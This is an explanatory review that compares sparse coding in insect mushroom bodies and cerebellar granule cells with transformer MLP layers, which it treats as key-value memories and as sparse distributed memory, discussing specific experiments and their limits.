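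### What keeps most Kenyon cells silent

A Kenyon cell fires only when several inputs arrive at nearly the same moment. In the locust, each cell receives input from about half of the projection neurons, roughly 400. A spike from one of these raises the cell's voltage by only about 0.085 millivolts, so about 100 have to arrive together to make the cell fire. The projection neurons fire in step with a shared rhythm of 20 cycles per second, which helps their spikes coincide. A fly's Kenyon cell has only about six inputs, but it also needs several at once. In the 2008 recordings from flies, the effect of each input faded quickly, so inputs that arrived at different times did not add up well.

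Experimenters have also changed the number of inputs to Kenyon cells. According to Parnas and colleagues, cells with extra inputs responded to odours more often, and those with fewer did so less often. Flies whose cells had extra inputs were also worse at telling similar odours apart.

A high threshold alone would make the code very sensitive to the strength of an odour. Jortner's simplified model of the locust shows why. It treats all connections as equally strong and gives each projection neuron an even chance of connecting to any Kenyon cell. For a given odour, the number of active inputs to a Kenyon cell then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With a threshold of 100 inputs, the share of Kenyon cells that fire is:

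| Active projection neurons (of 800) | Average active inputs per Kenyon cell | Kenyon cells that fire |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.1% |
| 180 | 90 | 8% |
| 200 | 100 | 53% |
| 220 | 110 | 92% |

Increasing the number of active projection neurons by about a tenth, from 180 to 200, would turn a sparse code into a dense one. The fly's code is similarly sensitive, though it involves fewer neurons. If a cell fired only when all six of its inputs were active, an odour that activated 59% of the possible inputs would make about 4% of cells fire. An odour that activated only 30% would make fewer than 0.1% fire, which is one or two cells out of 2,000, and the fly might not detect it. Lin and colleagues describe earlier models with the same problem. In those models, there was only a narrow range of sparse firing between silence and indiscriminate firing, and only inhibition across the whole population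 kept the cells within it for a wide range of odours.

In the fly, most of that inhibition seems to come from one large neuron in each hemisphere, the anterior paired lateral neuron, or APL. It extends through the whole mushroom body and releases GABA, which inhibits other neurons. The locust has a similar giant neuron, which responds more strongly to stronger odours. Kenyon cells excite this neuron and it inhibits them in return, so more Kenyon cell activity produces more inhibition.

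Inhibition earlier in the pathway could also make Kenyon cell firing sparse. Betkiewicz and colleagues simulated a simple insect brain with 1,000 Kenyon cells, in which inhibitory cells act on the projection neurons rather than on the Kenyon cells. They switched on and off both this inhibition and adaptation, a neuron's tendency to fire less after it has just fired. Inhibition determined how many Kenyon cells fired, while adaptation determined how briefly they fired. A simulation can show that these mechanisms are enough to produce sparse firing, but not how much each contributes in a living insect.

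The honeybee is less well understood. *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain* (Menzel, 2022) describes calcium imaging where projection neurons meet Kenyon cells. Odours produced distinct patterns in both the projection neuron terminals and the Kenyon cells. Recurrent inhibitory neurons contact those terminals and may be the bee's counterpart to the APL neuron. But *Neural Organization of A3 Mushroom Body Extrinsic Neurons in the Honeybee Brain* (2018) found no direct evidence in earlier work for what such feedback neurons do in bees. It suggests that sparse coding in bee Kenyon cells depends partly on GABA and partly on another effect that shortens the cells' responses.

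### Blocking the fly's feedback neuron

Lin and colleagues tested the feedback loop one connection at a time, mainly using a mutant protein that stops a neuron from releasing its chemical signals when the fly is warmed above 30 °C but leaves the neuron's electrical activity intact.

Blocking the output of all Kenyon cells made their own responses to odours much larger, so Kenyon cells must normally drive something that inhibits them. The projection neurons' responses did not grow, so the inhibition had to act within the mushroom body. Blocking only one class of Kenyon cell had little or no effect, presumably because the other classes still drove the inhibition.

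Lin and colleagues found that the APL neuron stopped responding to odours when they blocked the Kenyon cells' output, which confirmed that Kenyon cells drive it. Artificially activating the APL neuron almost eliminated the Kenyon cells' responses, and blocking its output greatly increased them. Images of Kenyon cell bodies during seven odours showed that blocking also made the patterns of activity broader and more alike. They calculated sparseness from image pixels rather than from individually identified cells, so the experiment shows that the code became denser but gives no new percentage of active cells.

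To test whether this affected the fly, they used a similar and a dissimilar pair of odours. The similar pair was two mixtures of isoamyl acetate and ethyl butyrate, in ratios of 4:1 and 1:4. For the dissimilar pair, they replaced the 1:4 mixture with δ-decalactone, which barely activates the fly's smell-sensing neurons. In an earlier survey of 24 types of these neurons, δ-decalactone produced a total of 286 spikes per second, compared with 2,030 for isoamyl acetate and 1,860 for ethyl butyrate.

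Each fly walked in a small chamber with a different odour at each end. Lin and colleagues first measured which end it preferred. They then exposed it to the 4:1 mixture for a minute while giving it electric shocks, and let it choose again five minutes later. Their genetic method randomly affected neither, one or both of a fly's two APL neurons. They tested 694 flies and dissected each one afterwards to identify its group. The flies were otherwise genetically the same, which makes the comparison unusually well controlled.

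At 32 °C, flies with both APL neurons blocked matched the controls in learning to avoid the 4:1 mixture when the alternative was δ-decalactone, but did worse than the controls when the alternative was the 1:4 mixture. At 21 °C, where the mutant protein has no effect, they matched the controls on both tasks. Flies with one blocked neuron did slightly worse than the controls with the 4:1 and 1:4 mixtures, but the difference was not statistically significant.

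Without APL inhibition, the Kenyon cells' responses to the two mixtures became denser and overlapped more, but their response to δ-decalactone stayed as sparse as before. This was probably because so little input reached them that their thresholds alone kept most of them silent. Lin and colleagues conclude that sparse coding helps flies tell odours apart only to the extent that it reduces the overlap between the responses to those odours.

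They acknowledge that blocking the APL neuron might impair discrimination in some way unrelated to sparseness. A conclusive test would require activating chosen groups of Kenyon cells with different amounts of overlap and training flies on them, but this was not technically possible. The flies still distinguished dissimilar odours normally, which rules out a general failure to learn.

Several earlier studies used a weaker intervention, reducing the APL neuron's production of GABA instead of blocking its output, and some found that flies learned better. When Lin and colleagues repeated this, Kenyon cell responses grew only slightly and their sparseness did not change. The researchers suggest that slightly more activity makes memories easier to retrieve, while much more makes similar odours hard to separate.

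The mushroom body can slowly adjust to changes in inhibition, which complicates such experiments. Parnas and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers kept the APL neuron of flies artificially active for four days. The mushroom body adapted by reducing inhibition and increasing excitation, which brought the Kenyon cells' activity back up. It did not adapt to a complete loss of inhibition.

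Later studies complicated the view of the APL neuron as a single control for all Kenyon cells. *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2020) found that activity in one part of the neuron inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more than distant ones, so it could work like several inhibitory neurons. In *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* (2021), Prisco, Deimel and colleagues found that the neuron evens out odour-evoked activity in the calyx, where projection neurons contact Kenyon cells. Both findings are consistent with the effect of blocking the whole neuron, but models that subtract the same amount of inhibition from every Kenyon cell simplify the real circuit.

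### Granule cells: sparse in theory, dense in recordings

David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that the granule layer turns its input into a sparse code, so that Purkinje cells could learn separate responses to similar situations. Golgi cells could plausibly keep granule cell activity low. Lackey, Heck and Sillitoe (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development*, describe them as inhibitory neurons whose axons contact the dendrites of granule cells. Golgi cells also have dendrites that extend up among the granule cells' axons, so they can respond to the same granule cells they inhibit. This resembles the APL neuron's feedback loop, although the inhibition comes from many Golgi cells instead of one neuron.

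For decades, few recordings could test the theory in large populations of granule cells, because the cell bodies are only 5 to 10 micrometres across and packed together. Calcium imaging made large samples possible, and 2017 studies in mice and zebrafish reported much more activity than Marr and Albus had expected. Hull's 2020 review of this work, *Prediction signals in the cerebellum*, describes granule cell responses during several behaviours as dense and redundant, meaning that many cells were active and carried similar signals.

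In *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017) studied zebrafish larvae as their eyes followed vertical bars moving left and right. They recorded 543 granule cells in six fish and fitted a model to each cell's fluorescence, with a separate sensitivity to movement in each direction. The model fitted 187 cells (34%) well. A few of these became more active for one direction and less active for the other, but most changed their activity for only one direction or in the same way for both.

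Some of the granule cells became less active when the bars moved, so they must already have been firing, unlike Kenyon cells, which are nearly silent without an odour. The 34% counts every cell whose activity followed the stimulus at some point in the cycle, including those whose activity fell, so it is not the share of cells firing at a given moment.

#### Objections to the dense recordings

One objection is that the fluorescent indicators are slow, which can make cells that fire in turn appear active together. In the zebrafish granule cells, fluorescence decayed with a time constant of about 1.7 seconds after a burst of firing. Suppose ten groups of cells each fire for half a second in a five-second cycle, so that 10% of cells are firing at any moment. If a cell counts as active while its fluorescence is above 30% of its peak, each group appears active for about two seconds after it stops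 firing, and about half of the cells appear active at once.

Sylvester and colleagues allowed for this decay in their model, so it probably does not explain why so many cells followed the stimulus, but it does make the number of cells firing at any one instant uncertain. The dye could also hide activity, because one or two spikes from a cell may change its fluorescence too little to detect. In their tests, fluorescence rose in proportion to firing rate between 2 and 30 spikes per second, but this gives little information about isolated spikes.

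The reported share of active cells also depends on which cells researchers count. Software that identifies cells by their changing brightness leaves out silent ones. If 1,000 granule cells are in view, the software detects 200 of them, and 150 of those respond to a stimulus, the reported share would be 75% but the true share would be 15%. Sylvester and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using fish whose granule cells carry a green fluorescent label whether or not they fire. Each fish had about 700 labelled cells in each half of the part they studied, and they recorded about 90 per fish, so the sample was small, but the cells weren't chosen for their activity.

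Hull also points out that researchers had mostly observed dense responses during complex behaviours, when the cerebellum probably receives many signals at once. Suppose that each granule cell has four independent inputs and fires when at least three are active. If 10% of mossy fibres are active, 0.4% of granule cells fire. If 50% are active, 31% do. If Golgi cells then made the granule cells harder to excite, so that all four inputs had to be active, the share would fall to 6%. The same circuit could therefore produce a sparse code when an animal hears a single tone and a dense one when it runs. Testing this would require recording the same granule cells during simple and complex stimuli, and measuring how many mossy fibres were active each time.

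Hull also notes an argument that a layer can separate similar inputs without a sparse code, as long as it expands them and makes them less correlated. Part of Marr and Albus's theory could then be right even if its prediction of sparse firing is wrong.

*Comparing the Representation of a Simple Visual Stimulus across the Cerebellar Network* (2024) used calcium imaging in zebrafish larvae and found granule cells with sustained responses of varying strength, as well as patterns of activity that unfolded over many seconds and could represent the passage of time. If different cells are active at different times, the share active over a whole trial will be larger than the share active at any one moment. This is consistent with dense results over long recordings, but larval zebrafish have a small cerebellum, so it remains unclear how many granule cells fire together in an adult mammal.

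The evidence now favours a denser granule cell code than Marr and Albus expected, at least in active animals. It is too early to give a single percentage for all granule cells, because their activity depends on what the animal is doing and the recordings blur together events a second or two apart.

### Comparison with a transformer's active fraction

Kenyon cells are closer in sparsity to trained transformers than zebrafish granule cells are. Their active fraction of 5–10% is within the range of averages for trained ReLU models, which runs from 2.7% in T5-Base to 16% or more in others. The 34% for zebrafish granule cells is nearer to the 50% of an untrained layer, but the figures measure different things.

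| Layer | What counts as active | Time covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly Kenyon cells | Reliable response to an odour | One odour presentation, typically seconds | 5–10% |
| Zebrafish granule cells | Fluorescence that follows the moving bars | Whole stimulus cycle | 34% |
| T5-Base hidden units | Output above zero | One token | 2.7% |
| Fifth layer of Wild and Anderson's model | Output above zero | One token | 2.6% |
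| The same layer | Output above zero at least once | 512 tokens | 50.7% |

In the last two rows, the same hidden layer is sparse for one token but about half active over a sequence, so measured sparsity depends heavily on the period of observation. An odour that lasts for seconds might correspond to a single token, because it is one stimulus, or to a sequence, because the brain receives a changing stream of spikes throughout. A recording of granule cells during continuous movement is more like a sequence. The share of granule cells firing at each moment could therefore be much smaller than the third that follow a stimulus over its whole cycle.

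A Kenyon cell responds with a whole number of spikes over some period, so its smallest possible response is one spike. A ReLU unit's output can be any positive number, so a unit counts as active at 0.001 even though it adds almost nothing to the layer's output. A Kenyon cell's response to the same odour also varies between presentations, whereas a trained MLP layer always gives the same output for the same input vector unless the model adds noise.

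One way to reduce the difference is to use a measure that takes the size of each response into account. Betkiewicz and colleagues use a common one, which they calculate from spike counts as

s = 1 − (mean of a)² / (mean of a²)

where a is a cell's response and the means run over all cells. If a fraction f of the cells respond equally and the rest are silent, both means equal f times a constant, and s works out to 1 − f. So 1 − s acts as an effective active fraction. For example, if 10 of 100 units have an activation of 1, it is 10%. If one unit has an activation of 10 and the other nine have 1, it falls to 3.3%, because a single unit dominates. Researchers could calculate this for ReLU outputs as well as spike counts, although they would still have to choose a period over which to count the spikes.

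The Kenyon cells' low percentage also has a different cause. A Kenyon cell's threshold is fixed in the short term, so a stronger odour would activate many more cells if the APL neuron did not inhibit them. In a ReLU layer without bias terms, doubling the token's vector doubles every unit's input without changing its sign, so the same units stay active. The layer therefore needs no inhibition to keep its active fraction steady when its input grows, but nothing limits how many units one token can activate.

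## The hidden layer read as a key-value memory

An MLP layer's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its hidden unit's activation. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster et al., 2020) proposed that this sum is how a language model retrieves what it has learned. In this view, each key responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the matching value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. For example, a key might respond to descriptions of a period of time that end in "a", and its value might favour "while".

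### The difference from a softmax memory

Researchers had already built neural networks with an explicit memory of keys and values. Those networks use the softmax function to turn the matches into weights:

wᵢ = exp(kᵢ·x) / (exp(k₁·x) + exp(k₂·x) + …)

The output is then w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, as in an MLP layer, but the weights always add up to 1. Suppose three keys have dot products of 2, 1 and 0 with the token's vector. Softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while ReLU gives activations of 2, 1 and 0. Adding a fourth key with a dot product of 3 lowers the first three softmax weights to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 but doesn't change the ReLU activations. Softmax thus makes the units compete, somewhat as the fly's APL neuron does by inhibiting each Kenyon cell in proportion to the activity of the others.

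In its purest form, a key-value memory is a lookup table in which each input activates one unit. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, build one in a small theoretical transformer. Its MLP has one hidden unit for every token in the vocabulary. Each unit's key is its token's vector, and its value holds the log-probability of every possible next token. The token vectors are nearly perpendicular, so each token activates almost only its own unit. The model that Geva and colleagues examined couldn't work this way, because it has a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens and only 4,096 hidden units per layer.

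### Keys and values in a 16-layer model

That model has 16 layers and 247 million parameters, and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Geva and colleagues picked ten hidden units at random from each layer, 160 of 65,536 in all. For each unit, they searched the training text for the 25 prefixes (beginnings of sentences, cut off at any token) that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

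Annotators found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as prefixes ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more of them concerned meaning, such as prefixes about television shows. One unit in layer 5 had both kinds. Nearly all its top prefixes ended in "press", used either for pushing a button or for the news media.

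To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. They checked whether the value's highest-scoring token was the token that followed the unit's top prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose from layer 11 onward, to as much as 3.5% of units. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004% of the time.

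That baseline makes the agreement look more impressive than it is, because common words follow prefixes far more often than rare ones. "The" makes up roughly 5% of English text, so a value that favoured it would often be right by chance. Pairing each key with another unit's value from the same layer would have been a fairer comparison. Better evidence comes from the 100 values that favoured a single token most strongly, 97 of them in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of these, the favoured token followed at least one of the unit's top 50 prefixes. In the best cases it followed nearly all of them. For example, one value favoured "part", which came next in 92% of its unit's top prefixes, as in "owing in large part".

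Geva and colleagues suggest that the lower layers may hold values that only later layers can use, in which case scoring those values against the vocabulary would give meaningless results. This leaves the "value" half of their account with little direct support in more than half of the model.

### Hundreds of values in each output

Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 prefixes from text outside the training set and found that a typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units, or roughly 400 to 2,000, whereas a lookup would retrieve only one value or a few. The active fraction was lowest around layer 10, where the patterns that units responded to also became more semantic. These layers are much denser than those of T5-Base, where 2.7% of units are active.

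They then compared the layer's top token, calculated from the whole sum, with the top token of each unit in the layer. In every layer, the top token differed from every unit's for at least about 68% of prefixes. To see how this can happen, suppose one unit gives three tokens scores of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3. The sums are 3, 4 and 3, so the middle token is the layer's top token, although it is not the top token of either unit.

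The remaining cases look more like retrieval, but of very simple patterns. In 60% of them, the next token was a common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the prefix was shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model stores very common patterns in single units and combines units for the rest.

The layer's output also rarely determines the prediction by itself. The residual stream's top token usually stayed the same after the MLP layer added its output, even though the layer's own top token was different. When the residual stream's top token did change, it rarely became the layer's top token and more often became one that neither had ranked first. "Memory" is therefore a reasonable name for where the information is stored, but retrieval means adding up hundreds of weak contributions.

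### What the top examples leave out

The patterns that annotators found describe each unit only at its most active. If a unit is active on 10% of 100 million tokens, its top 25 prefixes are one in 400,000 of the cases where it contributes to the output. It could behave quite differently in the rest.

There is some evidence that a unit's weaker activations can mean something different from its strongest ones. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a study of image networks, looked at units whose descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of activating images well. Many images in the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things, only loosely related to the description. In a Llama language model, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts can occupy different ranges of one unit's activation, so a weak activation may indicate a different concept rather than less of the same one.

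Top-scoring examples can also share a pattern when they are ranked by a random direction instead of a single unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the ten sentences that scored highest on single entries of BERT's final output vector. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of these sets, 82% of sets chosen by a random direction in the same space, and 14% of sets of random sentences. The patterns also varied by dataset, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns per entry across the four tested. One entry seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset and to dated historical events in another.

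These were entries of the model's output vector, not hidden units, and there is more reason to expect hidden units to be meaningful because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. But Geva and colleagues used a single dataset and did not test random directions, so random keys might have scored nearly as well as their 160 out of 160. The agreement between keys and values in the upper layers is harder to explain by chance, since a random key would not be expected to match its value.

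Gated layers need a further correction because their units can also have negative activations, which a search for the highest activations misses. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a unit in OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" only if its activation is negative. A gated unit's two keys are usually close to perpendicular, which makes the unit more selective. If the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both dot products are positive in only a quarter of the plane, whereas a single key's dot product is positive in half of it.

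Many gated units also write back something similar to what they read, which is closer to editing the residual stream than to fetching a stored answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gerstner and Schütze found that a quarter of units have a value that points roughly along, or opposite to, one of their keys. In layers 7 to 11, around half do. Most of these units strengthen a direction already present, perhaps adding something related, such as Dublin when Ireland is present.

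### Whether single units store facts

Geva and colleagues found units that respond to phrases and topics. A stronger claim is that particular units hold particular facts, such as that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces this claim to a 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues, who attributed each fact to two to five hidden units. Dai and colleagues scored each unit by how strongly the probability of the right answer depended on its activation. Setting the highest-scoring units to zero made the right answer less likely and left other tokens mostly unaffected.

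Niu and colleagues applied the same method to grammar, and it worked about as well. In BERT, it identified one unit for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Turning off the plural unit made plural words less likely, but it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not plural but occurs more often with plural nouns. The unit therefore seems to track which words appear together rather than a grammatical rule. The edits reversed at most 5.2% of the model's final grammatical choices. In another group's tests on facts, such edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

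A low success rate may mean either that the units don't store the fact or that other units store it too. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) cites evidence that several units can encode the same fact, in which case turning off a few would have little effect.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that rewrites an MLP layer's weights instead of turning off units. After they changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of token use rather than knowledge. That may be right, but the failures also fit the key-value reading. A key that responds to "the capital of Canada" need not respond to a prompt about Rome, so a memory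 of this kind would store the fact in one direction only.

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the method of Dai and colleagues on 20 prompts in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The method picked out the same eight units in 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts, whereas units that stored facts should have differed from one fact to another. Setting each prompt's top 20 units to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these units adjust a prediction that attention has already assembled. The experiment covered only the final layer of one small model, where little remains to be done except adjust the prediction, so it provides little evidence about storage in the middle layers.

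The best recent evidence for single units comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for units that respond consistently to one person, place or organisation, using prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The origin of Donald Trump". For each of 200 well-known names, they took the most consistent unit in Qwen2.5-7B, and 99% of these units were in the first six layers.

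To test whether the units affected recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors down to −3. For 131 of the 200, this damaged recall about the matching name while the model otherwise kept working. For Barack Obama, a normalised recall score dropped from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump barely moved. In the reverse test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector for all names, and activated one name's unit. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five next tokens 63.3% of the time when they activated the correct name's unit, and 1.8% of the time when they activated the wrong one.

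These are large effects, but both interventions were strong. Multiplying an activation by −3 subtracts three times what the unit normally adds, which disturbs the model more than removing the unit would. For the second test, Yona and colleagues chose the best activation strength separately for each name, which they acknowledge may inflate the result. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other model families they tried. In their list, Madrid shares a unit with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy.

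Even taken at face value, the experiment doesn't show that single units store facts. Yona and colleagues selected units that responded to a name regardless of which attribute the prompt mentioned, so the Obama unit probably contributes something like "this is about Obama", and other parts of the network supply the answer. Yona and colleagues describe the units as access points to more widely distributed knowledge.

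Counting weights also suggests that facts are spread across units. In the 16-layer model, a unit that held one fact would use 2,048 weights, 1,024 each for its key and value, though identifying one token out of 270,000 takes only about 18 bits. Doubling the length of the vectors would double the number of weights per fact. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites several studies in which the number of facts trained models stored grew with model size at the best rate theory allows. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reports that MLPs built by hand from a simple encoder and decoder can match the scaling of trained ones. Storage that efficient would be hard to achieve without sharing units between facts. Consistent with this, *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) found that editing features learned by a sparse autoencoder erased private facts better than editing single units.

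A transformer could contain both dedicated units and units shared among many concepts. Early layers can reserve units for common patterns because there are relatively few of them, as *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) suggests, while the finer concepts of later layers far outnumber the available units. Frequent names may well have their own units, but most facts probably do not.

### The value of a Kenyon cell

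The same equation fits the mushroom body, but different parts of it can be learned. A Kenyon cell's key is the set of projection neurons that contact it, and its value is the list of its synaptic strengths onto the output neurons. This list has at most a few dozen entries, compared with 1,024 for a value in the 16-layer model. None of the entries can be negative, because a Kenyon cell excites the output neurons it contacts.

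Suppose a smell activates 100 Kenyon cells that each contribute 1 unit of input to an output neuron. Pairing the smell with a shock halves the strength of all 100 synapses, so the same smell now produces an input of 50. Among other smells that activate 100 cells, one that shares 60 of them with the first smell produces 70, and one that shares 5 produces 97.5. The memory is spread across all 100 synapses, and losing one of the cells would change the output neuron's input by only about 1%. In this respect, the memory resembles the summed output that Geva and colleagues measured more than a single unit that represents Barack Obama.

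A fly would probably also need luck to acquire a cell that responded to one important smell and nothing else. Training can move a transformer's key towards a name that appears often enough, but a Kenyon cell, on the standard account, keeps the largely random inputs it got during development.

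## Sparse distributed memory as the link between MLPs and the cerebellum

In the fly example, 100 Kenyon cells each hold a small part of one memory, and different smells share some of the cells. Sparse distributed memory (SDM), described in Pentti Kanerva's 1988 book, gives exact rules for this kind of storage. "Sparse" means that the memory has few units compared with the number of possible inputs. With 64 binary inputs, there are 2⁶⁴ possible patterns (about 18 billion billion), and the memory has units for only a tiny sample of them.

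### Writing and reading

Each SDM unit has an address, which determines what activates it, and a storage vector, which starts at zero. Each item also has an address and a value. In an image classifier, for instance, the address might be an image and the value its label. To write an item, SDM finds every unit whose address is close enough to the item's and adds the item's value to the storage vectors of those units. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, every address has length 1, and "close enough" means a dot product of at least some threshold c. For all the items at once, the write rule is

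Xᵥ = Pᵥ b(PₐᵀXₐ)

The columns of Xₐ and Xᵥ are the units' addresses and storage vectors, and the columns of Pₐ and Pᵥ are the items' addresses and values. The function b equals 1 when the dot product is at least c and 0 otherwise.

To read, SDM takes a query ξ, activates every unit close enough to it and adds up their storage vectors:

y = Xᵥ b(Xₐᵀξ)

Replacing Xᵥ with the right-hand side of the write rule gives

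y = Pᵥ b(PₐᵀXₐ) b(Xₐᵀξ)

The last two factors multiply out to one number per item. That number is a sum over all units, and a unit adds 1 to it only if it is close to both the item and the query. The output is therefore

y = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …

where p₁ is the value of the first item and N₁ is the number of units that the item shares with the query. The nearer an item is to the query, the more units they share and the more the item contributes.

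Suppose eight units are evenly spaced around a circle, and each is active for anything within 90 degrees of it (c = 0). Item A is at 60 degrees, B at 190 and C at 290, so each writes to four units. The query is at 95 degrees.

| Unit | Position | Storage vector | Active for the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | A + C | no |
| 2 | 45° | A | yes |
| 3 | 90° | A | yes |
| 4 | 135° | A + B | yes |
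| 5 | 180° | B | yes |
| 6 | 225° | B + C | no |
| 7 | 270° | B + C | no |
| 8 | 315° | C | no |

The four active units add up to 3A + 2B. If A, B and C are labels, the memory returns A, which is the nearest item to the query. Unit 4 stores only the sum A + B, so nobody could tell from that unit alone what went into it. Bricken and colleagues call such a sum a superposition, which is a different use of the word from feature superposition. The memory still returns A because the other active units together hold more of A than of B. With so few units A's lead is small, and losing unit 3 would leave a tie.

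The read rule has the same form as an MLP layer, y = V σ(Kᵀx). The units' addresses correspond to the keys in K, the storage vectors to the values in V, and b to the nonlinear function σ. The write rule has a counterpart in training. If the loss is half the squared distance between the output y and a target t, one step of gradient descent changes the value vᵢ by ηaᵢ(t − y), where aᵢ is the unit's activation and η the learning rate. When all values are zero, y is also zero and the step adds ηaᵢt, which is SDM's write weighted by the activation. Later steps add only the part of the target that the layer doesn't yet produce. If a unit's activation is zero, its value doesn't change.

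An MLP also learns its keys, while Kanerva's addresses are random and fixed. Real data occupy a small part of the input space, so many random units would never activate. If the units move towards the data but the threshold stays fixed, some units activate for too many items and their sums become too noisy to use. To fix this, James Keeler proposed in 1988 varying the threshold so that the same number of units is active for every input. This is the Top-K rule that Bricken and colleagues adopted.

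### Attention or MLP

SDM was first matched to a different part of the transformer. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, started from the weights N₁, N₂ and so on. In Kanerva's original version, addresses are strings of bits, and two addresses are close if they differ in at most d places. With 64 bits and d = 5, one of the settings that Bricken and Pehlevan consider, it is possible to count the addresses that are close to both an item and a query:

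| Bits in which item and query differ | Addresses close to both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,300,000 |
| 2 | 1,270,000 |
| 4 | 231,000 |
| 6 | 36,000 |

Every two extra bits of difference divide the overlap by about six, so the overlap shrinks approximately exponentially. Attention also uses exponential weights. It stores one key and one value for each token, and a query reads the values using a softmax over its dot products with the keys. A constant, β, sets how quickly the weights fall as the dot products get smaller. If the vectors all have length 1 and β has the right value, attention and SDM give nearly the same weights. Bricken and Pehlevan examined a type of transformer that normalises its queries and keys, and found learned β values between about 10 and 25. This is roughly the range in which SDM works well, although the theory behind that range assumes random items, and a language model's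 items are far from random.

SDM resembles both attention and MLPs because its read rule can be written equivalently as a sum over stored items or as a sum over hidden units. Attention still has its items, the tokens in the current text, so it can weight each one directly without hidden units. An MLP no longer has its items, the training examples, and keeps only the sums stored in its units. If an MLP worked like SDM, it would still weight the training examples exponentially, but the weights would come from the overlap between the units active for each example and those active for the query, so the layer would need no softmax.

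In 2021, Bricken and Pehlevan proposed the cerebellum as a biological implementation of attention and also interpreted MLP layers as SDM with long-term memories. The second interpretation relied on earlier work that replaced the MLP layers with extra learned keys and values inside attention, without loss of performance. The 2023 paper distinguishes the roles of attention and MLPs more clearly. Attention retrieves precisely but only from the current text, whereas an MLP can draw on anything from training but retrieves with more noise. The noise arises because the MLP's units only approximate the addresses of the items. Summing many items may also help the MLP learn general patterns.

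By that division, the cerebellum belongs with the MLP because it stores memories in lasting changes to synapses. But the mathematics doesn't establish this match, and a model that fits two such different components is weak evidence about either. Better evidence would have to come from the details of the circuit or from experiments with MLPs built to the same plan.

### The match to cerebellar cells

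Kanerva noticed early on that the cerebellum has the wiring his model requires. Bricken and colleagues match the model's parts to those of the cerebellum as follows, and the fly has similar equivalents.

| SDM | MLP | Cerebellum | Fly mushroom body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, or address of an item | Input vector x | Activity of mossy fibres | Activity of projection neurons |
| Unit | Hidden unit | Granule cell | Kenyon cell |
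| Unit's address | Key | Dendrites of a granule cell | Claws of a Kenyon cell |
| Rule for which units are active | ReLU or Top-K | Inhibition by Golgi cells | Inhibition by the APL neuron |
| Storage vector | Value | Synapses of a parallel fibre onto Purkinje cells | Synapses onto output neurons |
| Value to be written | Error signal in training | Climbing fibres | Dopamine neurons |
| Output | Output y | Firing of Purkinje cells | Firing of output neurons |

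A granule cell's axon, or parallel fibre, crosses thousands of Purkinje cells, and the strength of each contact is one entry of the storage vector. During reading, a Purkinje cell computes one entry of y by adding up the contacts from all the active granule cells. During writing, each entry of the storage vector has to change separately, and only in the active units, which is the hardest requirement for a biological circuit to meet. In the cerebellum, each Purkinje cell has a climbing fibre that wraps around it and changes its contacts with the granule cells that are firing at the time. Researchers have not settled whether climbing fibres carry the value to be learned, as in Kanerva's model, or an error, as in gradient descent.

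Other parts fit less well. Kanerva's addresses contain both +1 and −1, so the same input would have to excite some units and inhibit others, whereas mossy fibres only excite granule cells. Bricken and colleagues therefore allow only positive weights. Their keys are still dense, with only about 20% of weights close to zero, while a granule cell has about four inputs. This is the biggest anatomical difference between an MLP and a cerebellum, and their model doesn't remove it. When they pruned the weights to make the keys sparser, the network forgot its earlier tasks.

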